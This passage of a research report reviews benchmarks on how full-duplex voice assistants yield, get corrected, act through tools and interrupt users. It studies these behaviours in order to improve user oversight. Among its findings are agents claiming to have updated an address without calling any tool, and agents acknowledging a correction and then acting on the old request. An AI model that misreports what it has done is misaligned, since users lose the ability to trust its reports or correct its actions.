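| Interrupt | Cut in to help the user or warn of danger | 3–68 | 0–20 | 0–9 | 9–67 |

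The commercial systems hardly ever murmured or cut in, so their follow-through scores for those two actions are based on only a few cases. They scored low on taking a turn mostly because, in two of the three kinds of case, the reply had to begin within half a second of the user finishing.

The ten models scored between 94.7 and 100 per cent on stopping, and the four commercial ones all scored 100. But Dong and colleagues set no deadline, so a model that ignored the user and finished its answer six seconds later also counted as having stopped. Yield latency, the time between the user's interruption and the system falling silent, is more informative. The next table gives each model's median yield latency and the number of words spoken in that time, assuming 2.5 words a second. The last column, calculated from the case counts behind the published scores, gives the share of stops that came only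 after the user had finished the interrupting remark.

| Model | Median yield latency (seconds) | Words the user hears | Stops that came after the user had finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 0.96 | 2 | 15% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 1.61 | 4 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.74 | 4 | 23% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.80 | 5 | 37% |
| Grok Voice | 2.37 | 6 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 2.41 | 6 | 35% |
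| BayLing-Duplex | 3.05 | 8 | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.47 | 9 | 49% |
| FLM-Audio | 4.13 | 10 | 59% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 5.20 | 13 | 75% |

Suppose the voice assistant in the kitchen is saying, "There's a table on Friday at seven, and they'll hold it with a forty-pound deposit, so shall I go ahead?" The cook says "No, Saturday" straight after "Friday". A system that takes 1.6 seconds to stop gets as far as "at seven, and they'll". The delay is a nuisance, but the cook can still tell that the objection cut the sentence short. A system that takes 5.2 seconds gets as far as "so shall I". By then the cook has long finished objecting and can't tell whether the voice stopped because of the objection or is about to treat "No" as an answer about the deposit.

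Consistency also matters, because people can get used to a delay that is always the same. The middle half of GPT-Realtime-2.1's latencies fell within a range of 0.22 seconds, while for Moshi, the fastest model, that range was nearly two seconds. When Moshi stopped talking before the user had finished, it started again too early in 29 per cent of cases.

The interruptions behind these figures were ordinary remarks, such as "And for the speech recognition part, we need a microphone," so the figures don't show how quickly a system reacts to a sharp "stop". Dong and colleagues also didn't test the products that brought full duplex to the public in 2026, including GPT-Live, the Thinking Machines model, NVIDIA's PersonaPlex and VoiceChat, and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which came out after they had finished. They call all 14 models they tested full-duplex, but Thinking Machines points out that commercial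 voice services generally use a separate component to detect turns. The perfect scores for stopping may therefore come from turn-based systems with good barge-in. A model that has to predict its own silence may not do as well.

### Stopping for the wrong sound

A system can stop quickly by stopping for any speech it hears. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, which tested five systems from 2024 and 2025. While each system was talking, they played it one of four things: a real interruption, a murmur such as "uh-huh", a remark the user addressed to someone else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine") or a stranger's voice in the background. Only the real interruption should have made the system stop and respond.

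GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking 0.23 seconds after a real interruption began, much sooner than the other systems, and addressed what the user had said in 78 per cent of cases. But it also responded to 91 per cent of remarks meant for someone else and 93 per cent of background speech, so a television could silence it too. Amazon's Nova Sonic, by contrast, correctly carried on after 98 per cent of background speech, but it took 2.25 seconds to stop for a real interruption, and in 71 per cent of those cases it then went back to its old answer.

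Those systems are out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. GPT-Realtime-2.1 yielded fastest of the commercial systems that Dong and colleagues tested in September 2026. It was also the worst of all ten systems at continuing to speak when the user said something to someone else, such as "Hey Marcus, could you switch off the projector?" It kept talking in 3.2 per cent of cases and fell silent for more than half a second in the rest. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which took more than twice as long to yield, kept talking in 80.6 per cent. The trade-off between yielding quickly and talking through such remarks isn't exact, since Moshi yielded faster than GPT-Realtime-2.1 and still kept talking in 37.8 per cent.

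Thinking Machines did not publish a score for each situation in this benchmark, so its average doesn't show how much of its lead over rivals comes from giving way to users and how much from ignoring other people. The rivals' scores suggest that more reasoning isn't enough to handle these situations well. Gemini scored 54.3 when set to think as little as possible and 45.5 when set to think hard.

For oversight, stopping too readily seems better than not stopping readily enough. A user who loses an answer to a passing remark can say "go on", but one whose refusal goes unheard may not get another chance. Still, an AI that breaks off whenever a child asks a question is tiring to use. People may start muting the microphone when they have company, which also blocks corrections. Developers who hear complaints about false stops can easily respond by making the system harder to interrupt.

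A better remedy is to give the system more information about who is speaking. *FireRedChat* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, describes a detector that compares each 10 milliseconds of sound with a stored profile of the main user's voice and interrupts playback only for a match. The paper compares it with the detectors in two open-source toolkits, LiveKit and Ten, by measuring how soon after the user began speaking each one could recognise 90 per cent of real interruptions. Ten's detector needed 90 milliseconds, but 78.1 per cent of the noises and other voices in the test also set it off. LiveKit's needed 140 milliseconds and had a false-alarm rate of 33.4 per cent. The new detector needed 170 milliseconds and had a false-alarm rate of 10.2 per cent.

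The extra 80 milliseconds compared with Ten is a fifth of the length of a spoken word, a very short delay for avoiding most of the false stops. These are the developers' own figures for one component, and they measure detection, not how soon the AI stops speaking. Still, they suggest that the trade-off between missed interruptions and false stops comes partly from poor information, and that a system can reduce one without increasing the other much.

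*FireRedChat* is also one of the few sources to report results in a language other than English, but it separates the languages only for detecting when the user has finished speaking, not for interruptions. Its developers tested interruptions with 1,000 utterances each in Chinese and English and published one combined figure. In the test of detecting when the user had finished, LiveKit's detector was right 86.2 per cent of the time in English and 70.8 per cent in Chinese. The other two detectors scored between 94 and 96 per cent in both languages, so the gap is avoidable, but a developer who tests only in English won't find it.

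Dong and colleagues used recordings in English and varied only the accents of some synthetic voices. A system that stops for murmurs would probably stop talking more often with the Japanese speakers in Maynard's comparison, who murmured more while listening than the Americans did, but none of these tests can confirm or rule that out.

### When somebody else says "no"

A system tied to one voice can miss corrections, because the person who notices a mistake may not be the one who made the request. Suppose the cook asks the system to book Friday and a partner calls from the next room, "No, Saturday." If the system listens only to the cook, it will book the wrong night, but if it can't tell the two voices apart, it will treat the correction as the cook's own.

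Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, found that current models usually make the second mistake. They built 2,000 test recordings in which one person speaks to an assistant and another breaks in. In one example, someone asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion says, "No, let's just get the usual." The assistant was supposed to use the companion's remark if it helped the user, for instance by correcting an error, and otherwise ignore it. Five models, including a version of ChatGPT, did this in 19 to 24 per cent of cases.

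That score alone might be unfair, since the models had never been shown the researchers' rules, and the ChatGPT model still scored 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness. A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers took exchanges whose words could plausibly have come from one person and re-recorded them in a single voice. The ChatGPT model gave nearly the same answers to both versions, so its answers evidently depended on the words and very little on who said them.

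Telling a model that several people were in the room didn't help much. The instruction raised one open model's score from 24 to 37 per cent, largely because the model began ignoring the second remark whether or not it mattered. Training the same model on two-voice recordings raised its score to 82 per cent, but it also began to wrongly detect a second person in 86 per cent of the single-voice recordings, because it had learned to associate certain phrases with interruptions. Adding ordinary one-person requests and single-voice copies of the ambiguous exchanges to the training data cut that error to 16 per cent, while the main score held at 83 per cent. On 100 recordings of real people, the trained model scored 60 per cent, up from 17.

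All these models were turn-based and answered in text after both people had finished. Lee, Song and colleagues leave full-duplex systems for future work. The problem looks harder there because the companion's "no" can arrive while the model is speaking, and the model has to decide within a few frames whether the "no" came from someone entitled to stop it.

Better hearing won't determine whose corrections the AI should accept. The cook might be glad if a partner corrected the day but furious if a guest changed the restaurant. When the researchers showed people the responses that their own rules called for, about 65 per cent said they would be satisfied and 30 per cent said they wouldn't.

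### When the user does not want silence

In human conversation, a speaker who hears a correction doesn't necessarily stop. In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used a test they call Duplex Cue to study how speakers respond when listeners interject. From 80 unscripted English conversations, they picked moments when a listener spoke while the speaker was mid-thought. They sorted the listeners' remarks into backchannels, interruptions that tried to take the floor, and collaborative contributions, such as supplying a missing name or correcting a detail. Then they noted whether the speaker carried on unchanged, yielded, or adapted by responding to the remark without giving up the floor.

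To compare PersonaPlex with the human speakers, the researchers gave it up to two minutes of the preceding conversation, as if it had been the one talking. Starting eighty milliseconds before the listener's remark, they let the model continue on its own for ten seconds while the listener's recorded audio kept playing.

Human speakers adapted to 68.2 per cent of 66 collaborative contributions from listeners, while PersonaPlex adapted to 34.8 per cent. The model continued unchanged in 42.4 per cent of cases and yielded in 22.7 per cent. In one case, the speaker was searching for a name and the listener offered it. The human speaker used the name and went on, whereas PersonaPlex continued with a different guess. A test that measured only whether the voice stopped would not have distinguished these two responses.

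The human speakers yielded to 39.3 per cent of interruptions, and in another 45.9 per cent they answered or acknowledged the other person and kept talking. PersonaPlex yielded more often, to 50.8 per cent. A benchmark that rewards the fastest stop would therefore mark most of the human responses as failures.

The numbers are rough. The study covers one model, and the 34.8 per cent describes only cases where PersonaPlex was speaking when the remark came. It was silent in 86 of the original 300 cases. A language model did most of the labelling, and a human checker agreed with it on 14 of 20 collaborative remarks and on 68.6 per cent of the responses it had labelled as adapted. The people and software that sorted the remarks could also see how the speaker had reacted. A remark that the speaker took up smoothly would have looked more collaborative, so, as Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge,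 part of the 68.2 per cent is true by definition. The gap between the human speakers and the model is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its size could change a lot if the labellers could not see the speaker's reaction.

Designers also have a reason not to copy the human figures. Two people chatting have an equal right to speak, but an assistant is talking because the user asked it to, and the user can withdraw the request. If the cook says "four of us" while the voice is describing a table for two, stopping as fast as possible is the wrong target, and the best response may well be "for four, then" with no break. If the cook says "no, leave it", stopping as fast as possible is a very good target, but an assistant that behaved like the people in the recordings would keep talking more often than not.

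Dong and colleagues also tested subtler cues. A listener's "Yeah. Yeah." can suggest that the speaker could wrap up, and a puzzled "Hmm?" can suggest that something needs a simpler explanation. The models rightly kept talking in 85.4 per cent of the "Yeah. Yeah." cases and 88.9 per cent of the "Hmm?" cases. But when they did keep talking, they shortened the answer in only 4.5 per cent of the "Yeah. Yeah." cases and simplified it in only 5.7 per cent of the "Hmm?" cases. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did not shorten its answer in any of 99 attempts.

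Ambiguity may explain some of these low scores, because the researchers decided what each sound called for partly by looking at what the human speaker in the original recording did next. A person who heard only "Yeah. Yeah." might not have guessed that they were supposed to hurry up. But ambiguity alone is unlikely to explain a failure rate of about 95 per cent, so users of these systems are probably better off saying what they want than relying on the polite hints that save people from interrupting each other. The models did far better when people interrupted with an explicit request such as "I get it, just the takeaway." Grok Voice and the Qwen model resumed in time after 82 and 91 per cent of such requests, respectively, and when they did, they shortened the answer properly about four times in five.

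### Silencing the system and correcting it

*SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated user for testing voice assistants, distinguishes three reasons people interrupt: they have heard enough and want to move on, they want something explained ("Which address?"), or they need to correct an error ("No, it's three"). In the first case, the assistant only needs to stop talking. In the other two, the user also needs a better answer, and if a booking is already going through, stopping the speech may not prevent the mistake.

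The commercial systems that Dong and colleagues tested recovered from interruptions fairly well. Multiplying the scores for immediate success and follow-through gives the share of interruptions after which a system both spoke up in time and made the right adjustment: 68 per cent for Grok Voice, 70 for GPT-Realtime-2.1, 76 for Gemini and 78 for the Qwen model. Moshi fell silent faster than any of them but was very hard to correct, scoring 17 per cent overall and 10 per cent when the interruption corrected something it had said.

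These scores measure only whether the next response made the adjustment the user wanted. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) set a tougher test. At a fixed point in the system's answer, a simulated user broke in with new information, such as a smaller budget or a dietary restriction. Human reviewers then checked the rest of the answer against a list of requirements written for that conversation, and a single miss meant failure. Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5 per cent of the 200 conversations, an August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime passed 45 per cent, Amazon Nova Sonic 2 passed 26.5 per cent and Gemini Live 2.5 passed 16.5 per cent.

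The 527 failed conversations were mostly of three kinds. In 182, the system didn't properly apply the correction. For example, when a user interrupted to rule out caffeine, the system acknowledged this and then recommended a drink with caffeine in it. In 202, the system lost track of something the user had told it earlier. In 131, it dealt with the interruption but dropped the original request. So in most failures, the system lost something other than the correction. If a user changes a booking to Saturday, the system might change the day but forget that the table is for four, or stop searching for somewhere that takes dogs.

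Modi and colleagues also tested whether the interruption caused the failures. They repeated 48 of the conversations, giving the systems the same new information after the answer had finished, and failures fell from 92 to 55. With these systems, a user who wanted a correction to take full effect did better to wait until the system finished speaking, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the case for full duplex.

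That finding needs some caution because conversations entered the benchmark only after an automatic check had flagged a failure by at least one system. The pass rates therefore describe difficult cases, not everyday use. Some of the improvement in the repeat runs may also be luck, since a system that fails once won't always fail again. The systems tested are old, and they are the kind of commercial service that Thinking Machines says full-duplex models will improve on. Thinking Machines could still be right, because a model that receives "Saturday" as one more piece of a continuous stream might update its answer more smoothly than one that has to break off and start again. EchoChain would be a good test of this, but its published results don't include GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model.

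It is much harder for users to hear whether a correction has worked than whether the system has stopped. Third-position repair depends on a reply that reveals the misunderstanding, but a fluent "Got it, Saturday" may hide it. The systems in EchoChain could give an acknowledgement like that and then continue from the old assumption. The cook would learn more by asking the system to read back the whole booking, including the details that weren't supposed to change.

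## What if the AI acts before the user has finished speaking?

Reading a booking back helps only while there is still time to change it. If the system says "Friday" when the cook wanted Saturday, the cook can correct it in the next sentence, and nothing outside the kitchen has changed. If the system has already paid the forty-pound deposit and texted the other guests, the cook has to try to get the money back and text everyone again. The restaurant may keep the deposit, and a guest who saw the first message may already have hired a babysitter.

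Voice systems act through tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. Some tools do no harm if called too early, such as a search for free tables at a restaurant, because the system can discard the results and search again. A payment or a sent message is much harder to undo. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation of someone's speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can carry out. They stress that deciding whether the user has stopped talking is separate from deciding whether to act. In a simple turn-based system, one detector effectively makes both decisions. A full-duplex system can reply at once and act later, but it can also act while the user is still talking.

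### One request, second by second

Suppose someone tells a voice assistant, "Book me in with the dentist on Tuesday," pauses for half a second and adds, "no, Thursday." The timeline below assumes the user speaks 2.5 words a second, and the delays inside the two computers are made up for illustration.

| Seconds from the start | User | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Finishes saying "Tuesday" | |
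| 3.4 | Silent | The assistant recognises "Tuesday" |
| 3.5 | Silent | The assistant calls the booking tool, asking for Tuesday |
| 3.7 | Starts to say "no" | |
| 4.3 | Is saying "Thursday" | The assistant recognises "no" |
| 4.5 | Finishes saying "Thursday" | |
| 4.7 | Silent | The assistant recognises "Thursday" |
| 5.0 | Silent | The clinic's computer records the Tuesday appointment |

Until 3.5 seconds, the user can correct the assistant without anything having to be undone, because the assistant hasn't sent the clinic a request. From then until 5.0 seconds, the assistant can still prevent the mistake, but only if the clinic's software accepts a cancellation while it is processing the request. After that, the Tuesday appointment is booked and somebody has to cancel it.

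When the assistant recognises "Thursday", it has 0.3 seconds left to cancel. It would have 0.7 seconds if it reacted to "no", since it doesn't need to know the new day to put the old one on hold. Calling the tool earlier would shorten both times by the same amount. So a faster service can leave the user with less control. If the clinic's computer took half a second to record an appointment, it would finish at 4.0 seconds, before the assistant had recognised any part of the correction.

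An assistant that waited for a full second of silence before booking would still be waiting when the user said "no". It would then call the tool at 5.5 seconds to ask for Thursday. If the user had nothing to correct, the same rule would delay the booking by 0.7 seconds.

### Changing one's mind mid-sentence

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on requests like this. It used 100 recordings from 12 speakers, including non-native English speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. The speakers acted out scenarios in their own words, with hesitations, false starts and corrections. The requests covered travel, finance, housing and online shopping. The systems answered them by calling mock tools, which responded instantly and affected nothing real.

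The tool-selection score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missing and unnecessary calls. A task counted as completed only if the system called exactly the right tools and gave each one the right details. The last column shows how often a system called a tool before the user had finished speaking.

| System | Tool selection | All tasks completed | Self-correction tasks completed | Early calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
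| GPT-Realtime | 0.876 | 60% | 59% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 0.817 | 54% | 35% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 0.786 | 49% | 47% | 17.9% |
| Cascade (Whisper, GPT-4o, synthetic voice) | 0.803 | 45% | 18% | Not given |
| Grok | 0.797 | 43% | 29% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 0.794 | 41% | 35% | 23.2% |

In one hard case, the speaker changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan and its date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished, and searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished and got both details right. Ultravox also got both right, even though it made its call 0.18 seconds before the speaker finished. An early call can still be correct if it comes after the speaker's correction.

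Among the five systems with a published rate of early calls, GPT-Realtime had the lowest rate and handled corrections best, while the system with the highest rate handled them worst. This fits the timeline, but it's weak evidence that early calls cause the failures. GPT-Realtime also had the highest accuracy on the whole test, so it may just be a better model. The self-correction scores are all multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests they come from 17 recordings, although Lin, Chen and colleagues mention 21 scenarios with corrections. On 17 recordings, GPT-Realtime's lead over Gemini Live 2.5 is only two tasks.

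The cascade did worst on corrections, even though it was the only traditional turn-based design in the test. In the flight example, it called its first tool 1.79 seconds after the speaker had finished and still used Rome. The wait didn't help because its transcription model had finalised the text before the correction arrived, and the language model never received the word "Milan".

The scoring is also stricter than a user might be. A system that searched for flights to Rome, noticed the correction and then searched for Milan would fail, though the traveller would have lost nothing. Failing the system would be fair if the tool had bought a ticket to Rome.

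### What the user can hear

To correct an action in time, the user has to know it is about to happen. On average, five of the six systems called a tool before they said anything. GPT-Realtime first spoke about 2.5 seconds after its first tool call, and Grok about 5.3 seconds after. Ultravox spoke first, typically saying something like "Let me check on that" about two seconds before the call.

Lin, Chen and colleagues count such filler against a system because it often overlaps with the user's speech. But a short announcement could be very useful for oversight if it named the action. A user who hears "Booking Tuesday" knows what the system intends to do and can object, which isn't possible with "Let me check on that". Even an announcement that names the action doesn't prove that the system is carrying it out. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm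 checking that" doesn't confirm that background work has started.

Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the 100 requests, but in 86 per cent of those cases it had called tools. It was silent most often in the hardest tasks, where it failed to speak nearly half the time. A person who gets no answer may reasonably assume that the assistant didn't hear, and repeat the request.

In longer conversations, the opposite failure also occurred: an agent claimed to have acted when it had not. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, gave voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A language model played the customer, and some of the shop's customers changed their minds during the call. In one conversation, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Reviewers examined 91 failed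 conversations and traced 12 of them to the agent making something up.

Their test judged tasks mainly by comparing the company's database at the end of the call with the correct result, so an agent that made a wrong change and later reversed it could still pass, unlike in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the tasks in text. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear speech and no interruptions, and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise, varied accents and more natural turn-taking.

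For the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues also measured the effect of turn-taking alone. They added interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people, but left out the accents and background noise. Average completion fell from 55 to 47 per cent. OpenAI's agent lost 14 percentage points and Google's lost 11, while xAI's gained 4, which is about five of the 114 tasks and could be chance. The overall drop suggests that ordinary conversational behaviour can keep an agent from completing a task correctly, even when it can hear the words clearly.

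These scores are already dated. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark from August, describes current voice agents as far more capable than those in earlier tests such as *τ-Voice*. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on Tau3, which includes spoken tasks for the same three kinds of business. Today's products probably fail less often, but the booking record is still better evidence that a task was completed than the agent saying "done".

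### What "stop" reaches

Delegation makes it harder to stop an action because the voice model and the background model run separately. OpenAI's developer guide to delegation states: "Interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work running." OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes other cases in which a task continues after it appears to have been stopped. The table lists all these cases.

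| What happens | Effect on the voice | Effect on the background task |
|---|---|---|
| The user talks over the voice | It should stop, perhaps after a short delay | Continues unless the app cancels it |
| The app mutes the user's microphone | Can continue | Continues |
| The app instructs the voice model to stop speaking | It should stop | Continues unless the app cancels it |
| The app blocks a request | Can continue until the app redirects it | The app can cancel its own jobs, but a response already running on OpenAI's servers continues |

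A user who says "stop" therefore depends on the app's developer. OpenAI tells developers that the application decides whether to finish or cancel the work when a caller interrupts. If a user changes Friday to Thursday, OpenAI advises that the app should use Thursday and ignore any results for Friday. The app should report a cancellation only after it has succeeded. Ignoring an old result is enough for a search, but if the task was a booking, the user still has an appointment on Friday and hasn't been told about it.

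Developers can't cancel everything either. When OpenAI runs the background model, the app can refuse to carry out functions it controls. But some tools, including web search and a shell for executing commands, run on OpenAI's servers, and blocking the request in the app doesn't cancel a response already in progress there.

A system shouldn't cancel a task every time its voice stops. Some of the systems in the previous section fell silent for background speech, and if that also cancelled the task, a television could cancel a dentist's appointment. A user may also say "stop" because the explanation is too long, while still wanting the booking. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, keeps GPT-Live's delegated work running when the user talks over the voice, but lets developers mark tools that the model may cancel on request. This separates interrupting the voice from cancelling the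 task, although the model still has to recognise which one the user wants.

The distinction matters more now that ChatGPT Voice can control a computer and coordinate several agents. Fortune (2026) described people using the desktop version to request tasks in a "stream-of-consciousness" way. People thinking aloud often say things they take back a moment later, and by then an agent may already have started acting on them.

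OpenAI's user guides cover starting and redirecting tasks better than stopping them. *ChatGPT Voice* says that if someone on the web or a phone ends a call while a work task is running, the task can continue in text. *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that cloud coding tasks can continue while the user's computer is asleep. *Using voice* shows how to redirect a task by talking, with its progress visible on the screen. None of the three explains whether a spoken "stop" ends the running tasks.

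Such a control is possible. OpenAI let users of ChatGPT agent pause a task or stop it and receive partial results. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live also lets users cancel background tasks.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to hold an action until the request has stopped changing. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) offers some support for this. It tests a new full-duplex design on *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, where a turn-based version of Ultravox did better on some measures. The paper attributes this to the turn-based model making no premature calls. The full-duplex design often said something like "Okay, I am here" when the user paused, but it kept listening while it spoke, so its eventual tool call usually took account of the whole request. This suggests that a system can respond quickly, though sometimes impolitely, and still delay the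 action.

In the dentist example, waiting adds 0.7 seconds when there is nothing to correct. The published tests don't give a reliable figure for real systems. GPT-Realtime took 6.89 seconds on average to deliver its answer and Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.25, but they are different models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to waiting. A fairer test would run the same model with and without a hold.

Developers can recover some of the lost time by looking things up early. OpenAI suggests checking availability while the user is still describing what they want, discarding results that go out of date, and asking for any required confirmation before a consequential action. The assistant could have Tuesday's and Thursday's free appointments ready before the user settles on a day. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live's server already treats the newest message in its transcript as provisional, and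 an app could treat booking details the same way. Xu and colleagues describe early dialogue systems that already did something similar, storing partial interpretations as linked units so that correcting one could update everything that depended on it.

Spoken confirmation is slower. Asking "So that's Thursday at nine?" and hearing "yes" takes about two and a half seconds of speech, plus the gaps between speakers. OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-Realtime-2 is to confirm account changes, purchases and cancellations, but to let the model make simple, low-risk lookups straight away. It warns against confirming everything, which would add pointless questions. This seems sensible, but it is a supplier's advice, and neither benchmark separately measures how many mistakes confirmation prevents.

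A spoken "yes" can also be unreliable. In the realistic version of *τ-Voice*, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6 per cent of murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people. An agent that responds so readily might take a listener's "mm-hmm" as permission to pay. ChatGPT avoids this on the web and on phones by accepting approval only on the screen. The cook then has to put down the onion and wash their hands, which removes much of the reason for using voice, but the inconvenience is probably justified for a large payment.

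Making actions reversible adds almost no initial delay for the user. A restaurant could hold a table for ten minutes before charging a deposit, and an email app could wait ten seconds before sending a message. However, recovery can be slow or incomplete, and the system has to keep track of what it has already done. OpenAI warns that if a tool's response gets lost, the app should check whether the booking went through before trying again, or the user may end up with two bookings. The benchmarks provide little evidence for this remedy because they differ on whether it counts as success. A system that booked Tuesday, cancelled it and booked Thursday would fail under *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* but could pass under *τ-Voice*.

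To stop every task on command, the app has to keep a list of what is running. OpenAI already advises developers to give each action its own identifier and to number each revision of a request, so that the app can recognise finished work and discard outdated results. The app could use the same records to find what to cancel. This adds no noticeable delay to ordinary requests. The main drawback is losing work to false alarms, which an app could reduce by pausing tasks first and asking whether to cancel them. It should also say what it was too late to stop, for example, "I've stopped the search, but the Tuesday appointment had already gone through."

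Neither benchmark measures whether this works. The tools in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* finish instantly, so users never get the chance to cancel a task in progress. Ray and colleagues leave delays in tool calls for future work. Researchers could add a few seconds' delay to the mock tools, have users say "stop" at different points, and count how many bookings still go through.

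## When does the AI interrupt the user, and does it do so for good reasons?

A user can tell that the AI has interrupted, but not always why. Suppose a cook is talking to a voice AI. The cook says, "For dessert I thought we'd have," and stops to think, and the AI says, "Dessert sounds lovely!" The cook has also asked for help with French, so when they pronounce the "s" at the end of "clafoutis", the AI interrupts with "cla-foo-tee". Then a pan of oil catches fire, and when the cook starts to say they'll throw water on it, the AI says, "Don't use water."

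The AI mistimed its remark about dessert by speaking during a pause. In the French lesson, the user had asked the AI to interject, so staying silent would have been a mistake. Nobody had asked for the warning, and whether it was right depends on what the cook was about to do. All three sound alike at the start, and a simple count of interruptions does not distinguish them.

### Breaking into a pause

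For *Talking Turns*, an early user study, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 people, mostly themselves and their colleagues, talking to Moshi and to a cascaded system for about four hours each. They then trained a separate model on human telephone calls to predict, every 40 milliseconds, what would happen next, and used it to assess the systems' timing. Moshi talked over its users much less than people on the phone talk over each other, but it interrupted too aggressively and at moments when the model predicted that an interruption was unlikely. Those predictions reflect how often people interrupt each other on the phone, which is only a rough guide to what users mind.

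*FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems with synthetic speech. In ordinary exchanges, Moshi started talking before the user had finished 78.5 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini never did. But when the user paused with more to say, Gemini started speaking in 83.5 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for Moshi. Counting only overlapping speech would have missed Gemini's interruptions during these pauses. Both systems are now old.

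Some developers wouldn't count all of these interruptions as mistakes. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (2026) treats an interruption as valid if the user's intent is already clear enough for a complete reply, or if a factual or language error needs correcting at once. Under the first test, an assistant could validly interrupt after "Book me in with the dentist on Tuesday", even if the user was about to say "no, Thursday".

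### What makes a model speak up

Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) report the most carefully controlled test in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*. They wrote 40 first-person monologues on everyday topics, typically about 50 seconds long, and made ten versions of each that differed only in one utterance partway through. The speaker carried on after that utterance.

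One version had a neutral remark at that point as a baseline. In three others, the speaker asked the model a direct question, made the same request as a statement, or asked a rhetorical question. Four gave a listener another reason to speak: the speaker couldn't think of a word, repeated the previous sentence, passed on a false claim from some authority, or was about to do something dangerous. In the last two, the speaker said "that's all from me" without stopping or fell silent for 1.5 seconds.

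Silence invites a reply, so if a pause followed a false claim, it would be impossible to tell whether the pause or the claim had prompted the model to speak. Peng and colleagues therefore shortened all the other gaps between words to at most 0.12 seconds. They counted a model as speaking up if, within four seconds of the key utterance, it began a response of at least four words, which excludes responses like "mhmm". They played every recording at least five times to each of seven configurations from five model families. For six of these configurations, the table gives the percentage of trials in which each spoke up.

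| Configuration | Neutral remark | Direct question | Missing word | False claim | Danger | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| PersonaPlex | 10 | 34 | 22 | 7 | 16 | 83 |
| PersonaPlex with extra turn-taking training | 1 | 21 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| VoiceChat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42 | 35 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 68 |

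The seventh, a version of Moshi with similar extra training, spoke up after 15 per cent of questions, 18 per cent of silences and 1 per cent of false claims and dangers. In every configuration, the rate after a false claim or a danger was within six percentage points of the rate after the neutral remark. Raon-SpeechChat's high figures mean little because it talked almost continuously.

Rhetorical questions had almost no effect on the Moshi and PersonaPlex models, so the models were responding to being asked something, not to the form of a question. Saying "That's all from me" raised the rate at which PersonaPlex started talking by seven points, while real silence raised it by 73. The rules of human turn-taking allowed PersonaPlex to start after a silence, but the speaker had more to say. Even when the researchers restored the natural pauses, which lasted about 0.88 seconds at the end of a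 sentence, PersonaPlex started talking after 47 per cent of neutral remarks.

### Was the model about to object?

A model that says nothing might still have come close to speaking. To check, Peng and colleagues looked at the probabilities inside Moshi and PersonaPlex. In each frame, the next item in the text stream is either part of a word or one of two filler symbols, so the chance of part of a word is one minus the combined probability of the two fillers. If the fillers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.04, for example, that chance is 0.06, even if the software then draws a filler and the user hears nothing.

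In the first two seconds after a direct question, the average chance was 0.13 higher in Moshi and 0.07 higher in PersonaPlex than after a neutral remark. Silence raised it by 0.06 in Moshi and 0.30 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it was 0.03 lower in Moshi and 0.02 lower in PersonaPlex than after a neutral remark.

So the models weren't close to making a correction. Making a model a little readier to talk would probably add just as many interruptions after harmless remarks as after false ones. The test measures readiness to speak, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models had registered that the claim was false. They also didn't run this test on the dangers.

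Next they added 1.5 seconds of silence after the false claim or danger, to give the two models more opportunity to speak. Moshi spoke up 21 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent when the same silence followed a neutral remark. PersonaPlex spoke up about 80 per cent of the time whatever the speaker had said. Requests to interrupt helped even less. When the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt straight away if they said anything wrong or mentioned doing something unsafe, both models' rates stayed within three percentage points of their rates after a neutral remark.

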